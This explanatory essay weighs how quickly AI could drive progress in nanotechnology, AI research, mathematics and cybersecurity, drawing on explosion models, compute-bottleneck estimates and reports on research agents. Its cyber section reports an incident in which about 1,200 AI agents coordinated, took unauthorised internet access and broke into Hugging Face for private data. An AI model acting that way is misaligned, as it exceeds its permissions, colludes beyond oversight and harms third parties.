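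Drexler was right that molecular machines can build copies of themselves, since living cells do so. A dry machine that could make almost anything would transform industry, but the existence of cells does not prove that such a machine is possible. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might be, or what they could make, and called for experiments.

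Researchers have demonstrated only pieces of the idea. In 1989 IBM scientists spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms by dragging them across a very cold surface with the tip of a microscope. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order. The machine took about 12 hours to add each one, whereas a ribosome can add up to 20 a second. Other groups have made DNA structures that copy themselves from DNA parts prepared by chemists. None of these is close to an assembler that can make its own parts from simple materials.

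Forethought uses animals to estimate how fast replication could eventually become. In ideal conditions, a pair of fruit flies could produce about 200 adults in eight days, doubling the population in little more than a day each time. Rats take about six weeks to double. Both animals have brains, muscles and senses, so something this complicated can evidently copy itself in days or weeks.

But flies feed on yeast and sugar, which supply ready-made molecules much like those in their own bodies. A robot factory would have to start with ore, or wait for other machines to refine it. Forethought also concedes that nobody can program flies to build anything other than more flies. The analogy shows that no law of physics forbids very fast replication, but not when industrial machines could achieve it.

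Forethought says AI might develop advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first. Many molecular experiments are small and quick, so this route might need fewer new factories. It would still need instruments that can place and check individual molecules, and a long series of experiments to find which reactions work. Designing proteins may be the easiest place to start, since cells can make them and AI can already predict many of their shapes.

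## Progress that needs no laboratory: AI research, mathematics and software

A better program can run on existing chips the day it is finished, whereas a better robot has to be built in a factory. AI could therefore become far more capable without any new chips, laboratories or robots, in what is called a software intelligence explosion.

### A feedback loop in software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI can do every task in AI research. The chips that trained such a system could run enough copies of it to match millions of top researchers. Forethought estimates that AI software was already doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that these copies might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

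Each doubling of AI efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. In Forethought's simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs need a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 75% as long as the one before, the times add up to eight months, when progress in the model becomes infinite. In reality, physical limits would slow it before then. But if the second doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months, the next lasts four and a half, and progress keeps slowing.

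The balance depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 135% | 10 months |
| 1 | 100% | 5 months |
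| 2 | 71% | 2.8 months |
| 4 | 59% | 2.3 months |

Epoch AI's study of image-recognition software estimated r at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite later estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that at such values, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it.

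However, researchers gained more chips during the years these studies cover, so some of the progress may have come from extra hardware. Forethought first estimated r at 1 to 4, then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. At the high end of that range, progress would accelerate rapidly, and at the low end it would slow down.

### Computing power as laboratory equipment

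AI research is experimental too. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Economists can describe this with a production function:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to computing power, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Set K and L to 1 today, so that Y is also 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and Y approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ). With a at 0.5, the ceilings are:

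| ρ | Fastest possible progress with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's speed |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI took a value of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing and argued that a software intelligence explosion would soon run short of computing power. Tom Davidson (2025) replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.

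He also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In the formula, this is like doubling K, which doubles the ceiling.

AI researchers seem able to learn a good deal from experiments much smaller than the largest models. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments possible at that scale has fallen over the past decade. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments close to that scale are informative.

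Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a tenfold ceiling implausibly low for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. This is a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in computing power for training within a year.

The ceiling also depends on a. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is 20 times today's speed when a is 0.3, but only 2.4 times when a is 0.7. A reader of Davidson's post objected that both sides assumed a particular balance between chips and people without knowing which was scarcer.

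Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. If companies change their mix of chips and staff a lot when relative prices change, one can probably replace the other. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this response, and a value of 1 or more means that limited computing power puts no ceiling on progress.

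Their two models produced opposite results. Using total computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so computing power would not impose a ceiling. Using the number of experiments near the size of a company's largest model, they estimated −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the largest scale became more expensive.

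The data are not enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to estimate. They acknowledge that it could make the second result badly wrong.

Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, and at that pace a company could train at most four successive generations of models a year. Forethought suggests using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider both workarounds plausible but do not know how much they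 can help.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI would have to help researchers before its progress could accelerate without more people or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three numbers:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort, about 1%;
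- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, which is unknown;
- the number of index points gained per unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5 (measured on a logarithmic scale).

The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is greater than 1, so an extra index point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison between two Anthropic models 16 points apart. When the older one came out in early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

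Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but expect each extra point to become more valuable as AI takes over more of the work. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, but do not rule out that it soon could be.

### AI's judgement about experiments

If computing power is the bottleneck, progress depends heavily on how well AI chooses which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip and could run only one experiment at a time.

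The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because the experiments ran one after another, using less computing time meant a shorter wait for a result. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

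The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Newer models therefore reached a given standard much sooner, but their final scores with the full 40 hours improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

The models also had weaknesses. One of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, while the strongest human attempts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. None of the 540 solutions that models submitted included a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human solutions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although four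 problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

Models are also getting better at predicting what an experiment will show, which can make the experiment unnecessary. Given a description of the experiment and the earlier results, the best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between a simple guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

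Jaffe and Sherburn added their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model. If the recent trend held in real AI research and AI directed all of it, better choice of experiments could make progress self-sustaining across most of the model's range of assumptions. If a third of the budget still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

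### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates what share of the company's own tasks its agents completed unaided. Between March and October, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but at only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the rise may not reflect better AI.

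By Amdahl's law, the tasks that agents cannot do limit the overall gain. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the models' initial training had developed ideas with the company's Codex agent, and one said the agent had contributed important insights.

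Computing power may become a tighter limit on research as agents remove other limits. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then. In a survey, the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. This suggests that researchers value a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their staff.

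So far, the use of agents has grown far more than the measured speed of progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch index since August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate for the leading models since late 2024 was 14. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, and the two figures cover different periods. Much of the agents' recent work may also go into unfinished OpenAI models, so its effect could appear later.

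### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Research in mathematics can move quickly when computers do both the searching and the checking. A program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its language, so an AI can quickly find out whether an argument works and try again if it doesn't. AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and chemistry, because its experiments run on computers but the largest take months.

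DeBardeleben gives the example of the degree–diameter problem. The task is to find how many points a network can contain if each point has a limited number of links and no two points are more than a certain number of steps apart. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 combinations of these limits. From the start of 2026 to 7 October, contributors replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the combinations. The burst coincided with the arrival of better AI tools, though this does not prove that they caused it.

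That month, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and the model could work on many problems at once. OpenAI has also announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. It used up to 10,000 agents to produce the proof.

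DeBardeleben expects that the slow steps in mathematics will become formalizing proofs so that computers can check them, reviewing proofs that haven't been formalized, and absorbing the results. This delay affects people more than AI. Mathematicians may need years to understand hundreds of new theorems, but an AI system can use a theorem as soon as Lean has verified its proof.

Fast progress in mathematics might not carry over to other subjects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter to the wider economy. They think software, games and mathematics could accelerate first, because computers can check the answers. An AI could then become extremely good at improving its own code while a lack of measurements from patients still limited progress in medicine. But a narrow system might also discover a way to learn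 from much less data, which would help in almost every field.

### Damage through systems that already exist

Banks, hospitals, power grids and armies already depend on networked computers. A more capable AI could affect them before anyone built a new chip or robot, most clearly through cyberattacks. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The attackers did not have to build a factory or wait for customers to adopt a product.

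Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of the company's AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated with one another and gained internet access without permission. Without instructions to do so, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. OpenAI paused some of its training work while it strengthened its security.

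Slow deployment of new technology is therefore weak evidence that the risks will also arrive slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, but an attacker can disrupt equipment that is already in use.

Slow adoption can make an attack worse by delaying the defence. Microsoft released a fix for the weakness behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. AI might write the next fix in minutes, but a hospital would still have to check that the fix did not stop its equipment from working.

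But defenders also act through existing systems. A software company can send a fix to millions of devices overnight, a bank can freeze suspicious payments, and an AI company can cut off a user who misuses its model. After the NotPetya attack of June 2017, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in largely digital areas, because AI can speed up both. They contrast this with disease, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. They also cite an estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best private ones by about four months. Companies could use that time to help defenders find and repair weaknesses before most attackers had equally capable AI. This would help least in organisations that seldom update their software,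 and not at all if the attacker already had access to the best models.

A cyberattack can steal, disable or corrupt what already exists, but it cannot by itself manufacture weapons or medicines. Its effects may still last if people act on them. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, and that rivals who feared this might threaten or attack first. Those rivals could use weapons they already have.
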